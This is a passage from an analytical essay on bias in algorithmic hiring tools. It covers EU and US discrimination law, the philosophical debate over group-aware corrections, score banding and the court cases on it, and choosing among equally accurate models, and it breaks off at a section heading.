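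European law is more permissive about using group data to examine a tool. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their developers to look for bias. Data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted, lets developers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

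This permission concerns data protection and does not create an exception to discrimination law. A developer may use ethnic data to find a faulty input, but an employer that gives applicants extra points for their ethnicity must still satisfy the rules on positive action. The distinction between auditing a tool and using group membership as an input is clearer in British data protection law, which lets organisations process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about a particular individual under the same provision.

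The conflict between the two kinds of discrimination also exists outside American law. A British employer with a biased tool can face a claim over its results, and another if it corrects them with a general preference. But the argument that the rule against unequal effects may itself violate the guarantee of equality is specific to the United States. EU directives define equal treatment as the absence of both direct and indirect discrimination, so a European court has much less reason to see one prohibition as a threat to the other. The court would expect the employer to justify the tool or change it.

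## The moral arguments for and against taking group membership into account

An employer that obeys the law in every country where it hires could still treat some applicants wrongly. When the number of interviews is fixed, some people will miss out on an interview if the employer leaves a biased tool alone, and others will if it corrects the tool. The employer has to ask which of these people would have a justified moral complaint.

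### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

Most arguments start from one of the two principles behind American discrimination law. Anti-classification forbids sorting people by race, sex or a similar trait, while anti-subordination forbids maintaining a group's disadvantage. Both developed as interpretations of the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. The law professor Owen Fiss gave anti-subordination its classic statement in 1976. Driver (2024), in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*, explains that Fiss wanted to stop judges from using anti-classification to strike down the new affirmative action programmes.

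Racially segregated schools violated both principles, because they sorted children by race and implied that Black children were inferior. The principles conflict over affirmative action, which sorts people by race to reduce a disadvantage, and a group-aware correction to a hiring tool raises the same conflict. In 1966 the federal judge John Minor Wisdom tried to combine the principles by calling the Constitution "both color blind and color conscious". In his view, the government may not impose a burden because of race but may take account of race to undo discrimination. This distinction is hard to apply to hiring, where helping one applicant usually means turning down another.

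Anti-subordination does not always favour the correction, either. Driver cites a 1974 dissent in which Justice William O. Douglas objected that racial preferences in law school admissions put "a stamp of inferiority" on the students they were meant to help. Derrick Bell, a leading scholar of racism in American law, made a similar complaint in 1979. Fiss had dismissed the worry in 1976, doubting that anyone believed such preferences lowered the status of Black people as a group. Whether he was right depends partly on what colleagues and customers believe. But stigma is a stronger objection to preferring weaker candidates than to correcting a faulty test, because a company that stops underrating women has not lowered its standard.

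### The case for blindness

The moral case for a group-blind tool starts from the claim that an employer owes every applicant judgment by the same standard. Suppose two people submit identical applications and the employer uses race to decide which one to interview. The other is turned down for something they didn't do and can't change. If that claim is right, the employer has wronged that person, even if its motive was good.

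A group preference may also disadvantage someone who had no part in the earlier bias. Justice Scalia wrote in 1995 that the Constitution does not recognise "either a creditor or a debtor race". If a company's recruiters favoured group A for 20 years, a 23-year-old applicant from group A is not to blame. A preference for group B to make up for that bias would still put that applicant at a disadvantage, while the people the recruiters favoured keep their jobs.

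This objection is strong only if the applicant would have won a fair contest. An applicant who was ahead because of a recruiter's error can lose that advantage without being blamed for the error, just as a customer whose bank credits them with someone else's money has to return it even though the bank made the mistake.

Another argument for blindness is that a group's average is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose scores in group A average 55 and scores in group B average 50, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A randomly chosen member of B will outscore a randomly chosen member of A about 36% of the time. An employer that gave everyone in B a bonus would help many people who did not need it. An employer that cared only about accurate prediction might do the opposite and mark everyone in B down. Blindness rules out both, so it can protect the disadvantaged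 group as well as the other one.

### The case for awareness

Defenders of group-aware tools can agree that every applicant deserves the same standard but deny that a blind tool always applies one. If managers rate women lower than men for the same work, and a blind tool selects everyone rated above 70 for an interview, women have to do better work than men to be selected.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) goes further and argues that an employer can wrong an applicant even when the data are accurate. Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks there is a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. A person compounds an injustice by treating it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the harm worse. Her clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. The higher price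 may accurately reflect her risk, since victims of abuse are more likely to die while the policy is in force, but it adds a financial loss to what she has already suffered.

In Hellman's hiring example, Aliyah's school was poor because the government divided resources unjustly. An employer turns Aliyah down because she lacks the skills it wants, not because she went to a bad school. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them. Hellman had developed the idea earlier, in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, from a court's remark that an employer discriminates afresh if its system "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination".

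Hellman treats this duty as only one reason among several, and accepts that the employer also has good reasons to want skilled workers. She suggests that the duty might make a difference only when candidates are close. Even without proof, good evidence that injustice caused an applicant to lack a skill gives the employer some reason to discount the deficiency, and that reason grows stronger with the evidence.

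### Eidelson's criticism

Eidelson (2021), a law professor at Harvard, agrees in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that an accurate tool can be objectionable, but gives a different explanation. His concern is inequality that follows a visible trait such as race. Employers who cannot observe skill directly guess it from race. Members of the disadvantaged group expect rejection and invest less in training, which makes the employers' guess more accurate. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then spread one person's losses to others, and stigma makes the rest of society less sympathetic. An equally large inequality that did not follow race would lack these effects.

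On this view, an accurate hiring tool is a problem because it keeps the pattern going. This holds even if the tool identifies the best future workers without error, and even if the pattern arose innocently. The objection does not require that the rejected applicant was personally wronged.

Eidelson argues that Hellman's examples are persuasive for reasons other than compounding injustice. Amy is already badly off, so charging her more would be troubling whatever the cause. An insurer that treats abuse as a pricing variable may also seem to accept the abuse. To set that second concern aside, he imagines a prisoner whose violent personality results from childhood abuse. The state refuses him early release after a personality test that it would find equally useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man only what it owes anyone who is as badly off, as responsible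 for their situation and as dangerous. By the same reasoning, an employer that rejects Aliyah for lacking a skill it would want in any world does not wrong her by compounding an injustice.

He also points out that Hellman's principle does not cover some familiar cases. For example, a needless height requirement excludes most women, but women's shorter average height is not the result of a past wrong. His own account can explain why the requirement is objectionable, since the requirement keeps women out of a job that men already dominate.

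In a published reply, which Eidelson quotes, Hellman stands by her view and suggests that the two of them may have different intuitions. She answers more fully in her earlier paper that the employer decides which skills to reward, knowing that unjust schooling helped determine who has them, so it cannot treat an applicant's skills as a fact it has nothing to do with. She could answer the height example by saying that compounding injustice is only one of the wrongs involved in discrimination. She also believes, for instance, that explicitly classifying people by race or sex often demeans them. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen takes a position between the two, arguing that the examples are better explained by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off.

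Eidelson better explains why society should care about accurate tools, but his account leaves out Aliyah's own grievance. An employer could reject her, hire a wealthy recent immigrant of the same race and still improve the racial pattern. Hellman's reason for hiring Aliyah rests on her own circumstances. The two views therefore support using different inputs. Hellman's gives an employer a reason to consider whether an applicant attended an underfunded school, which it can do without knowing the applicant's race, while Eidelson's gives it a reason to consider race directly.

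### A test that understates ability

Three cases illustrate what these principles imply. In each, an applicant from group A scores 72, an applicant from group B scores 70, and the employer has one interview slot left. Group B's scores are five points lower than they would otherwise be, and the reason differs in each case.

In the first case, the test understates the ability of everyone in B by five points, so the applicant from B has an ability of 75 and is the better candidate. A blind ranking puts the applicant from A first, and adding five points to the scores of applicants from B corrects the error. The anti-classification rule forbids this correction, but the moral idea behind the rule, that everyone should meet the same standard, supports it. The applicant from A has no good complaint about losing to someone more able.

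Most of the difficulty lies in knowing how much the test understates each applicant's ability. Suppose it understates half of group B by ten points and measures the other half correctly. The average error is still five points, but adding five to every group B score leaves the first half five points too low and the second half five points too high. An applicant from group A who lost the job to someone in the second half could fairly object that the employer had judged that person by a group average.

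Researchers have proposed making this kind of correction with a method called GIIU, which checks a large set of ratings for a systematic difference between groups and calculates how far to raise the lower-rated group's ratings. Tellhed explains that the method depends on assuming either that the groups perform equally well or that the real difference between them is known. If women's ratings average five points below men's and two of those points reflect a real difference in experience, the error is three points, and adding five would overcorrect.

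Bergman and Jönsson considered using GIIU on research grants. After controlling for other factors, they found a significant gender bias in the awards of at least some review panels. They think the method could reduce this bias, but would work better earlier in the review, on more detailed data. Such controls cannot rule out unrecorded differences, so an employer's confidence in the correction should depend on the quality of its data. Gunnemyr describes a more cautious version, in which the software warns evaluators that their ratings may be biased and prompts them to look again, but doesn't change the ratings itself. This makes candidates more likely to get individual attention, although a biased evaluator may ignore the warning.

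### A test that records unequal opportunity

In the second case, the test accurately measures a skill that schools denied many members of B the chance to learn, and the applicant from B is two points less skilled than the applicant from A. Since there is no error to correct, adding five points would favor the less skilled applicant because of how the difference arose.

Hellman's principle gives the employer a reason to do this, and a two-point gap may be small enough for that reason to prevail in an office job that a new recruit can learn. It would be a poor reason to hire a surgeon who could not operate safely. If the applicant from B went to an excellent school, the principle gives no reason to hire them. Eidelson's argument could still apply to that applicant, but only if hiring them would weaken the pattern. He gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules to help disadvantaged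 borrowers, many of whom then default and end up worse off. An employer could do similar harm by hiring people for work they cannot yet do and dismissing them six months later.

The applicant from A has a much better complaint here than in the first case, because they are the stronger candidate and did not cause the bad schooling. Fairness to that applicant is a reason for the employer to pay for training instead, so that the burden falls on the company rather than on one rejected person.

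But before treating the case as one of compensation, the employer should check what it wants to predict. A test can measure present skill correctly and still underestimate how well someone will perform after a year in the job. A person who reached 70 at a bad school may learn faster than one who reached 72 at a good school. Xiang cites a similar example from university admissions in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. Knowing that a student was the first African American president of the student body at a mostly white school helps an admissions officer judge what the student achieved. If background improves the prediction in this way, an employer that uses it is correcting a measurement error after all.

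### A score that reflects customers' prejudice

In the third case, the score is the average rating that customers gave each applicant in a previous job. The applicant from B served customers better than the applicant from A did, but some customers mark down anyone from B. Without their prejudice, the applicant from B would have scored 75.

This score mismeasures service by five points, as in the first case, but it may correctly predict what future customers will say or spend. A group-blind employer that ranks applicants by the ratings uses one formula for everyone, but two people who did the same work would receive different scores because of their group. The employer would not be sorting people by race itself, but it would be acting on the ratings of customers who did. Someone who accepts anti-classification for moral reasons should therefore object to the raw score as strongly as a defender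 of anti-subordination does.

Eidelson accepts that discrimination can be profitable but thinks employers should be barred from it even when it is. His criticism of Hellman also has less force here, because the employer in Aliyah's case wants a skill that would be useful in a just world. The part of the customer rating that comes from prejudice would predict nothing there, so an employer that relies on it profits from the prejudice.

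The employer may still lose money by ignoring the prejudice, and a small shop may not be able to afford it. Hellman discusses the same difficulty for insurers. An insurer that refuses to charge victims of abuse more may lose customers to its competitors, so she suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. A similar rule for hiring would prevent a prejudiced employer from undercutting a fair one and leave prejudiced customers with fewer alternatives. The employer could also rely less on ratings and more on records of the work, such as how many problems each person solved.

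### Correcting an error and compensating for injustice

The two kinds of adjustment need different justifications. Adding five points has the same effect on the ranking in all three cases, so an employer may be tempted to defend one kind with evidence for the other.

| Question | Correcting a measurement error | Compensating for past injustice |
|---|---|---|
| What must the employer show? | The score understates what the person can do | An injustice left the person worse off, and this employer has a reason to make up for it |
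| How large should the adjustment be? | As large as the error | No measurement of the test can settle this |
| Who should benefit? | Everyone the test underrates, even if the error was innocent | The people the injustice harmed |
| When should it end? | When the test is accurate | When the employer has made up for the harm |

Xiang similarly distinguishes measurement error from real differences between populations, and expects people to object less to correcting measurement error. That seems right, because an employer can defend that correction to the applicant who loses out without mentioning history. Hiring is also a poor way to compensate people for injustice. The people harmed most may be too far behind to benefit from a few extra points, while those who gain an interview may have suffered least. Eidelson cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks cash payments would achieve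 rough compensation better than affirmative action.

His own argument about the racial pattern is a separate justification because it depends on the future effects of hiring and would support hiring people who had suffered no injustice themselves. An employer that relies on it needs evidence that its hiring will change the pattern, not just that the test is biased or that the group was once mistreated.

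### Whether an employer must answer for history

Some employers will reply that they did not create the inequality. American courts have often agreed that an institution may use race to remedy its own discrimination but not society's. In 1986 the Supreme Court called societal discrimination "too amorphous" a basis for a racial remedy. This position has some moral appeal, because a new company with ten employees did not fund Aliyah's school and cannot repair the damage done by a century of segregation.

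Xiang writes that it is reasonable to say that an algorithm's users are not responsible for the biased decisions in its training data, but they are responsible for the biased decisions it makes for them. An employer that knows its test underrates group B and keeps using it cannot blame whoever wrote the test. Xiang adds that the distinction between correcting past wrongs and preventing future ones does not hold for algorithms, because a model trained on biased decisions makes new biased decisions.

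Xiang's argument settles the first case but not the second. An employer using an accurate test isn't biased in the sense of misjudging anyone, so a reason to adjust the scores would have to come from something like Hellman's duty or Eidelson's concern about the pattern. Xiang leaves open what to do about real differences that stem from injustice.

The employer in the hiring paradox has less excuse than most, because it trained the algorithm on its own past hiring. Ajunwa describes how Unicru, an early supplier of hiring platforms, encouraged its clients to "clone your best people" by identifying their top salespeople. A company that follows this advice chooses to build its past hiring into its future hiring. Ajunwa also argues that much of the bias in hiring arises because American law lets employers use vague criteria such as "cultural fit". If this is right, the employer is responsible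 for its hiring criteria as well as its data.

Responsibility for bias is harder to assign when a supplier combines records from many companies. Xiang gives the example of a place with a history of biased policing that contributes its arrest records to a national dataset and then uses a tool trained on the whole dataset. Most of the tool's bias comes from other places' records, but some comes from its own. How much each contributor added to the bias matters a great deal for compensation, because somebody has to pay it, but hardly matters for correcting errors, since each user can stop relying on a score it knows to be wrong.

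Even an employer that caused the bias does not make up for it by favouring later applicants, because most of the people its recruiters wrongly rejected are not applying now. The back pay that Microsoft agreed to in 2020 is a better example of compensation, since it went to people who had applied during the period in question.

### A claim to the job or to a fair procedure

Applicants rarely have a claim to a particular job, since the employer could usually have withdrawn the vacancy or advertised it more widely. They can claim at most a fair procedure, one that selects people for reasons connected with the purpose of the job, unless the employer has announced how it will choose, in which case it owes them somewhat more. An applicant from A therefore cannot object to a correction merely because they lost an interview because of it, nor can an applicant from B object to a tool merely because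 it selected fewer people from B.

But people disagree about what makes a procedure fair. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past sexism denied women the necessary experience, 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women. A hiring committee ignores sex and judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time. It approves 194 men and 66 women, an impact ratio of 0.34.

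Every qualified applicant, male or female, had a 90% chance of approval, and every unqualified applicant had a 10% chance. In that sense the procedure was fair. Yet 84% of the men the committee approved were qualified, compared with 27% of the women. An employer that wanted approved men and women to be equally likely to be qualified would have to make approval easier for men or harder for women, for example by giving every man five extra points.

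Lippert-Rasmussen finds it implausible that fairness could require this. The men who would gain approval are mostly unqualified, and qualified women would have a lower chance than equally qualified men. His example is a good argument for blindness, because the employer could use sex to improve its predictions only by treating qualified women worse. It also shows the limits of a fair procedure, because the women who never got the experience were wronged before they applied, and the committee could not put that right by judging them accurately. If this employer kept them out, it owes them something, and a chance to gain the experience would be closer to what they lost than extra points for whoever applies next.

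## Replacing exact ranks with score ranges

An employer can also treat applicants unfairly by relying on differences too small to mean anything. If one applicant scores 68 and another 67 on a test with an error of three points, the employer does not know who is better, but a ranked list always puts the first one ahead. Salem and colleagues propose that employers stop ranking applicants when there isn't enough evidence to tell who is better. They present this as a way out of the hiring paradox, because it lets an employer account for bias and error in its data without setting quotas.

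### Rankings with gaps

In Salem and colleagues' first example, three candidates score 82, 68 and 67, and the employer can interview two of them. The score predicts job performance well but is accurate only to within three points. The candidate with 82 is clearly the best, since their true score is at least 79 and the others' are at most 71. The candidate with 68 has a true score between 65 and 71, and the candidate with 67 has one between 64 and 70, so either could be the better of the two.

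A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs uncompared. It must be consistent, so if Ann ranks above Bill and Bill above Carl, Ann ranks above Carl. Suppose one candidate has worked in the industry, another has an MBA and a third has both. The third ranks above the other two, but this information isn't enough to tell whether the experience is worth more than the degree.

The ranges can also differ in width. In another example, Max's true score lies between 80 and 90, Adam's between 85 and 87 and Trisha's between 92 and 95. Max is nonbinary, and the model predicts less accurately for nonbinary candidates because its training data contained few of them. Trisha is clearly ahead because her whole range is above the other two, but Max might be better or worse than Adam.

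An employer may be unable to rank some applicants even when every score is exact. Desai and colleagues imagine an employer that judges applicants by college grades and SAT scores and knows only that grades deserve between 60% and 80% of the weight. The employer can rank one applicant above another only if the first comes out ahead at every weight in that range.

### The five steps

Salem and colleagues set out the method in five steps:

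1. Collect and clean the records of earlier hiring, such as test scores, grades, experience and the later performance of people who got the job.
2. Measure how accurate the scores are and whether they favour any group.
3. Give each applicant a range, and rank one applicant above another only if their ranges do not overlap.
4. Adapt the selection procedure to the partial ranking. The employer prefers applicants whom nobody clearly beats and chooses at random where it cannot decide.
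5. Audit the process for compliance with discrimination law, and document the reasons for each choice.

The second step uses data on computer science job seekers from Aspiring Minds, an assessment company. Men and women scored similarly on a computer science test, but a simple model trained on the data scored women 16.95 points lower than men whose other attributes were the same. Women averaged about 455 in the training data and men about 478, and the model had learned to apply this group difference to individual women.

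The third step, setting the width of the ranges, leaves the employer the most freedom because there are several ways to do it. One is to make the width proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of past records, so that ranges shrink as the data grow. If the records cover 900 men and 100 women and the employer sets widths separately for each group, women's ranges will be three times as wide as men's. This formula accounts for how well the model has learned the average pattern, but not for how far individuals depart from it. With a million records the ranges would almost vanish, although two people with identical files would still perform differently. Salem and colleagues suggest a minimum width to allow for errors that more data cannot remove.

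Another way to set a range is to have several people assess each applicant and use the spread of their scores. If five interviewers give an applicant scores between 70 and 82, that is the range. The interviewers can narrow it by discussing the applicant further.

### What a random draw does to each applicant's chances

In the example with scores of 82, 68 and 67, the exact ranking gives the last candidate no chance of an interview. With score ranges, the first candidate is certain to get an interview and the other two each have a 50% chance.

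Longer chains are harder to handle because overlapping ranges do not mean that applicants are equal. Desai and colleagues describe three candidates in which the middle one overlaps with both others, but the top one is clearly better than the bottom one. An employer that treated every overlapping pair as equal would have to treat all three as equal. It can avoid this by filling one place at a time, each time drawing at random from the remaining applicants who are not clearly worse than anyone else remaining. The table shows the resulting chances for three applicants whose scores are accurate to within three points.

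| Score | Range | Two places, exact ranking | One place, random draw | Two places, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87–93 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 86 | 83–89 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 82 | 79–85 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The applicant with 82 can get a place only if the one with 90 already has one, so the draw never puts anyone ahead of a clearly better applicant.

But score ranges do give up some information. In the earlier example of candidates scoring 68 and 67, if every error of up to three points is equally likely, always choosing the higher scorer picks the worse candidate about 35% of the time. Tossing a coin does so 50% of the time, and the person hired has, on average, half a point less ability. In *McGowan v. Burstein*, a 1987 challenge to the use of score zones in New York, the judges saw merit in the complaint that zones neutralise a higher scorer's competitive advantage.

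Half a point is a small loss if it opens interviews to people whom an exact ranking would always exclude. The benefit grows when many employers use the same tool, since an applicant whom it underrates by one point could otherwise be rejected by all of them. An employer that wants to reduce the loss could weight the draw, giving the higher scorer a 65% chance and the other candidate 35%. Desai and colleagues also suggest narrowing the ranges with extra interviews or internships, which is better than a random draw when the employer can afford it.

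### What the banding cases approved

Banding treats scores that differ by less than the measurement error as equal, and American public employers have used it for decades. Salem and colleagues rely on several court cases about banding, all of which concerned civil service exams rather than trained models. The cases support different parts of the proposal.

The earliest case concerned a 1979 exam for the New York City police, which 36,797 applicants took. The city considered those who passed in order of their scores. In *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Serv. Comm'n* (1980), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this use of the exam unlawfully discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants, although it also threw out a 50% minority hiring quota that the trial judge had ordered. The court held that an employer may rank strictly by score only if the test is valid enough that a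 difference of one or two points probably reflects a difference in job performance. According to *Cuesta v. New York Office of Court Administration*, two-thirds of the passing scores lay within four points of each other, so such a ranking would have depended heavily on small differences that might not reflect job performance.

The appeals court took a similar position in *Brunet v. City of Columbus* (1995). Salem and colleagues quote it as saying that Columbus could not hire men and women in rank order from a single list, because the city had not shown that higher scores meant better performance. *Guardians* and *Brunet* are good authority against unjustified ranking, but rejecting such ranking does not amount to approving bands.

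*Kirkland v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (1983) approved score ranges. Minority sergeants in the state's prisons had sued over a 1981 exam for promotion to lieutenant. The state settled and grouped candidates into zones based on the exam's likely error. The court, in an opinion by Judge Lumbard, endorsed the zones because small differences in score "indicate very little about the candidates' relative merit and fitness" (quoted by Desai and colleagues). It added that an employer unable to justify its ranking could choose at random among those who passed, or among a suitable part of them. This is the best legal support for the random draw in the fourth step.

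But the *Kirkland* settlement also adjusted results by race, and the court approved it as a voluntary compromise without a full hearing on whether the exam was valid. State officials soon went further and raised minority candidates' scores on the captains' exam, apparently to forestall another lawsuit, according to the Northern District of New York's *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1983). Congress banned such adjustments in 1991. An employer can still cite *Kirkland* on small score differences but should not copy the whole settlement.

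The Boston case is weaker support than it first appears. In *Boston Police Superior Officers Federation v. City of Boston*, Campbell (1998) upheld the promotion of Rafael Ruiz, a Black sergeant who scored 88, ahead of three white sergeants who scored 89. Strict rank order would have promoted 18 of 90 eligible white sergeants and 2 of 16 Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.63. Promoting Ruiz made the two rates almost equal. An expert testified that scores within three points of each other were functionally equivalent, and nobody rebutted this.

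However, Boston had chosen Ruiz partly because of his race. The court used the three-point band to show that his advantage was slight, and it upheld the promotion as a remedy for the police department's own history of discrimination. It expressly said that its ruling did not permit the department to depart from rank order in future.

Even when candidates' scores are exactly tied, a public employer needs a compelling justification to choose among them by race. Boudin describes a later Boston case in which eight white officers sued over the promotion of three Black officers who, like them, had scored 84. In *Cotter v. City of Boston*, the appeals court eventually upheld those promotions too, but again because the city had shown a compelling interest in remedying past discrimination. An employer that draws lots among people with equal scores does not need that justification.

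The ruling most favorable to banding is *Bradley v. City of Lynn*, from a federal trial court in Massachusetts. Desai and colleagues report that the tests could not reliably separate candidates within eight points of each other, and that one expert saw no difference between scores of 92 and 100. The court called banding consistent with Title VII.

None of these decisions approved wider bands for one group than for another. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the banding cases involved ranges of the same width for everyone, centred on the original scores. Their method permits ranges that differ in width by group and are not centred on the original scores.

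### When the width depends on the group

There is a sound statistical reason to give some groups wider ranges. If a model was trained on few people like Max, its score for Max is less reliable. Salem and colleagues cite work by Emelianov and colleagues showing that a group whose scores contain more error can fare worse in selection even if the scores are right on average. Ranges of equal width would make Max's score look more precise than it is, or Adam's less precise.

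In the example, the extra width of Max's range makes no difference. If his range extended only one point either side of 85, as Adam's does around 86, the two would still overlap. But suppose Adam had scored 88, with a range of 87 to 89. Max would rank below him with a narrow range of 84 to 86, but would have an even chance against him with the range of 80 to 90. The only reason for the difference would be Max's group.

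Score ranges whose width depends on race or sex are hard to distinguish from separate cutoffs. Suppose the employer considers everyone whose range reaches 89. An applicant whose range extends one point either side of their score needs an 88, while one whose range extends five points needs only an 84. If the tool counts as an employment test, the score-adjustment ban forbids different cutoffs by race or sex, and a court is unlikely to allow them because the employer calls them ranges.

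Salem and colleagues reply that their method differs from race-norming because it does not force the groups' scores into the same pattern or produce a complete ranking. They are right, and this makes the method more individual than adding a fixed bonus. But two people with identical files would still have different chances because they belong to different groups. Salem and colleagues tie the use of protected information to cases such as *Johnson* or a valid affirmative action plan, a defence that has become much riskier since they wrote in 2022.

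Wide ranges can also hurt the people they are meant to help, because they help applicants who score just below a rival and harm those who score just above one. Suppose a nonbinary applicant who scores 91 is competing for one interview with Adam, who scores 88. With a range of one point either side, the nonbinary applicant is clearly ahead and is certain to get the interview. With five points either side, their range is 86 to 96, which overlaps with Adam's, so a coin toss decides who gets it.

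A cautious employer might use the ranges in a worse way, by comparing applicants' lowest possible scores. It would then prefer Adam, who cannot be below 85, to Max, who might be as low as 80. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that ranges could make underrepresented applicants look risky and lead employers to reject them. Desai and colleagues would prefer employers to be optimistic when uncertain, but an employer may have good reason to fear making a bad hire more than missing a good one. The employer could reduce the problem by having software carry out the draw and hiding the ranges from recruiters.

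### Uncertain scores and biased scores

Score ranges account for random errors in test scores, but they do little to correct a test that consistently scores one group too low. Suppose an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B both have an ability of 80, but the test understates everyone in group B by ten points. With a margin of error of three points, the applicant from group A has a range of 77 to 83 and the applicant from group B has a range of 67 to 73. Because these ranges don't overlap, the employer will wrongly conclude that the applicant from group A is clearly better.

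Widening group B's range to ten points either side makes the two overlap, but the new range runs from 60 to 80 and is mostly too low. The employer needs to move the range upwards. Salem and colleagues include a way to do this. For each group, the developer adjusts the predicted scores until their average and spread match those of the group's true scores in the past records:

adjusted score = (spread of true scores ÷ spread of predictions) × (prediction − average prediction) + average true score

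Suppose women's predicted scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, while their true scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 10. A woman with a prediction of 62 gets an adjusted score of (10 ÷ 5) × (62 − 60) + 65 = 69. The employer then puts a range around 69.

The adjustment corrects the bias if the records contain true scores. If the scores treated as true are ratings from biased supervisors, it will reproduce the supervisors' bias exactly. It is also the part of the method most open to legal challenge, because it changes people's scores according to their group before any range is drawn.

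An employer must be careful about which error its ranges measure, as the club example shows, in which membership had nothing to do with ability. With records of 100 members and 100 non-members, the ranges around their past hire rates would overlap at the usual 95% level, and the employer would draw lots. With 10,000 in each group, the ranges would separate, and the employer would again put every member first. The extra data would make it more certain of how often recruiters hired each group, but it would still not know who can do the job.

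### Why the disparity may grow

Score ranges do not always make the selected group more diverse. In four artificial examples, Salem and colleagues compare people whose exact scores meet a cutoff with people whose ranges reach it. In one example, nobody from the lower-scoring group meets the cutoff on exact scores, and using ranges adds one candidate from that group. In another, two members of the higher-scoring group meet the cutoff on exact scores, and using ranges adds two more from the same group.

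The result depends on who is just below the cutoff. Suppose 100 people from each of groups A and B apply for 30 interviews, and exact ranking selects 22 from A and 8 from B, an impact ratio of 0.36. The employer decides that it cannot tell the top 60 apart and draws 30 names from them at random. If the next 30 people on the list are 14 from A and 16 from B, the draw selects an average of 18 from A and 12 from B, and the ratio rises to 0.67. If the next 30 are 26 from A and 4 from B, the draw selects an average of 24 and 6, and the ratio falls to 0.25.

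Salem and colleagues regard this unpredictability as a legal advantage, since a method that can help either group is not a quota. It also means the method may leave the employer with the disparity that created the paradox. The employer would still have a better defence than before, because it could show that it had stopped relying on score differences it could not justify. But an applicant could argue that another tool would serve the employer equally well and produce less disparity.

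The width of the score ranges can affect which group benefits. In a simulated lottery by Desai and colleagues, one group had the higher selection rate with ranges of 10%, and the other did with ranges of 30%. They note that these widths might correspond to confidence levels of 75% and 95%, either of which an employer could defend. An employer that tries several widths and keeps the one with the best impact ratio no longer has a reason for its choice that is unrelated to race or sex. It should therefore choose the confidence level before it sees the results by group.

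### Ranges that do not use group data

An employer can avoid most of the legal difficulty by giving everyone a range of the same width. People with identical files then have identical chances, the banding cases directly support the practice, and the employer can explain its choice by the test's measured error. The final step is also neutral if the employer chooses among applicants with overlapping ranges by random draw rather than by race or sex. Equal-width ranges make no special allowance for groups that the model predicts poorly, but they prevent tiny score differences from determining who gets an interview.

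Salem and colleagues also propose clustering applicants by similarities in their data, without demographic labels, and measuring the model's error separately for each cluster. Applicants with unusual careers, for example, might get wider ranges because the model has seen few people like them. Desai and colleagues admit that these clusters may not match the groups the employer wants to protect. If they match closely, they are proxies, and an employer that chose them for that reason would invite the same objections as one that used group membership openly. The clusters are easier to defend if the employer chooses them because they improve its estimates of error.

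Basing each applicant's score range on the spread of several interviewers' scores has a similar advantage. It also comes closer to treating applicants as individuals, because the width of the range depends on how much the interviewers disagree about that person. However, this method is expensive for a company with thousands of applicants, and it fails if all the interviewers share the same bias.

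The version without group data is therefore a lawful and sensible improvement for an employer whose scores are roughly right but too imprecise for an exact ranking. It disproves premise 4 of the paradox only where false precision causes the disparity. An employer whose model has learned to predict biased decisions needs to change what the model predicts or the data it learns from.

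## Changing the model, the target or the applicant pool

An employer whose model has learned from biased decisions can respond without adjusting anyone's score. It can choose another model, change what the model predicts, learn more about unfamiliar kinds of applicant, or recruit from a wider pool. Most versions of these remedies apply one formula and one cutoff to everyone, which avoids the clearest forms of disparate treatment.

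### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten models that assess the same ten people. Each model is wrong about a different person, so all are 90% accurate. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Because of it, an employer can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing accuracy by choosing a different model.

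Suppose an employer tests two models on 10,000 past records. Model 1 is right 80.0% of the time and Model 2 79.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. There are then 200 new applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and each model selects 80 of them. Model 1 selects 50 from A and 30 from B, an impact ratio of 0.60. Model 2 selects 44 from A and 36 from B, a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. The table shows how this could happen if 50 applicants in A and 30 in B would do the job well.

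| | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers selected | 40 | 20 | 37 | 23 |
| Poor workers selected | 10 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Good workers rejected | 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 |

Both models find 60 good workers and make 40 mistakes. With Model 1, a good worker from A has an 80% chance of selection and a good worker from B has a 67% chance. With Model 2, the chances are 74% and 77%.

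To find a model like Model 2, a developer can search as follows:

1. Divide the past records into three parts.
2. Train many models on one part, varying the inputs, the settings or the random choices.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on another part, and drop any model that falls short of the current one by more than a margin set in advance.
4. On the same part, compare the remaining models' selection rates by group and choose the model with the smallest gap.
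5. Test the chosen model on the last part, which had no role in the choice.

Only the last two steps need group data, and no model receives it. Black and colleagues, including Pauline Kim, think using the data this way should not raise a disparate-treatment concern.

### How far a search can go

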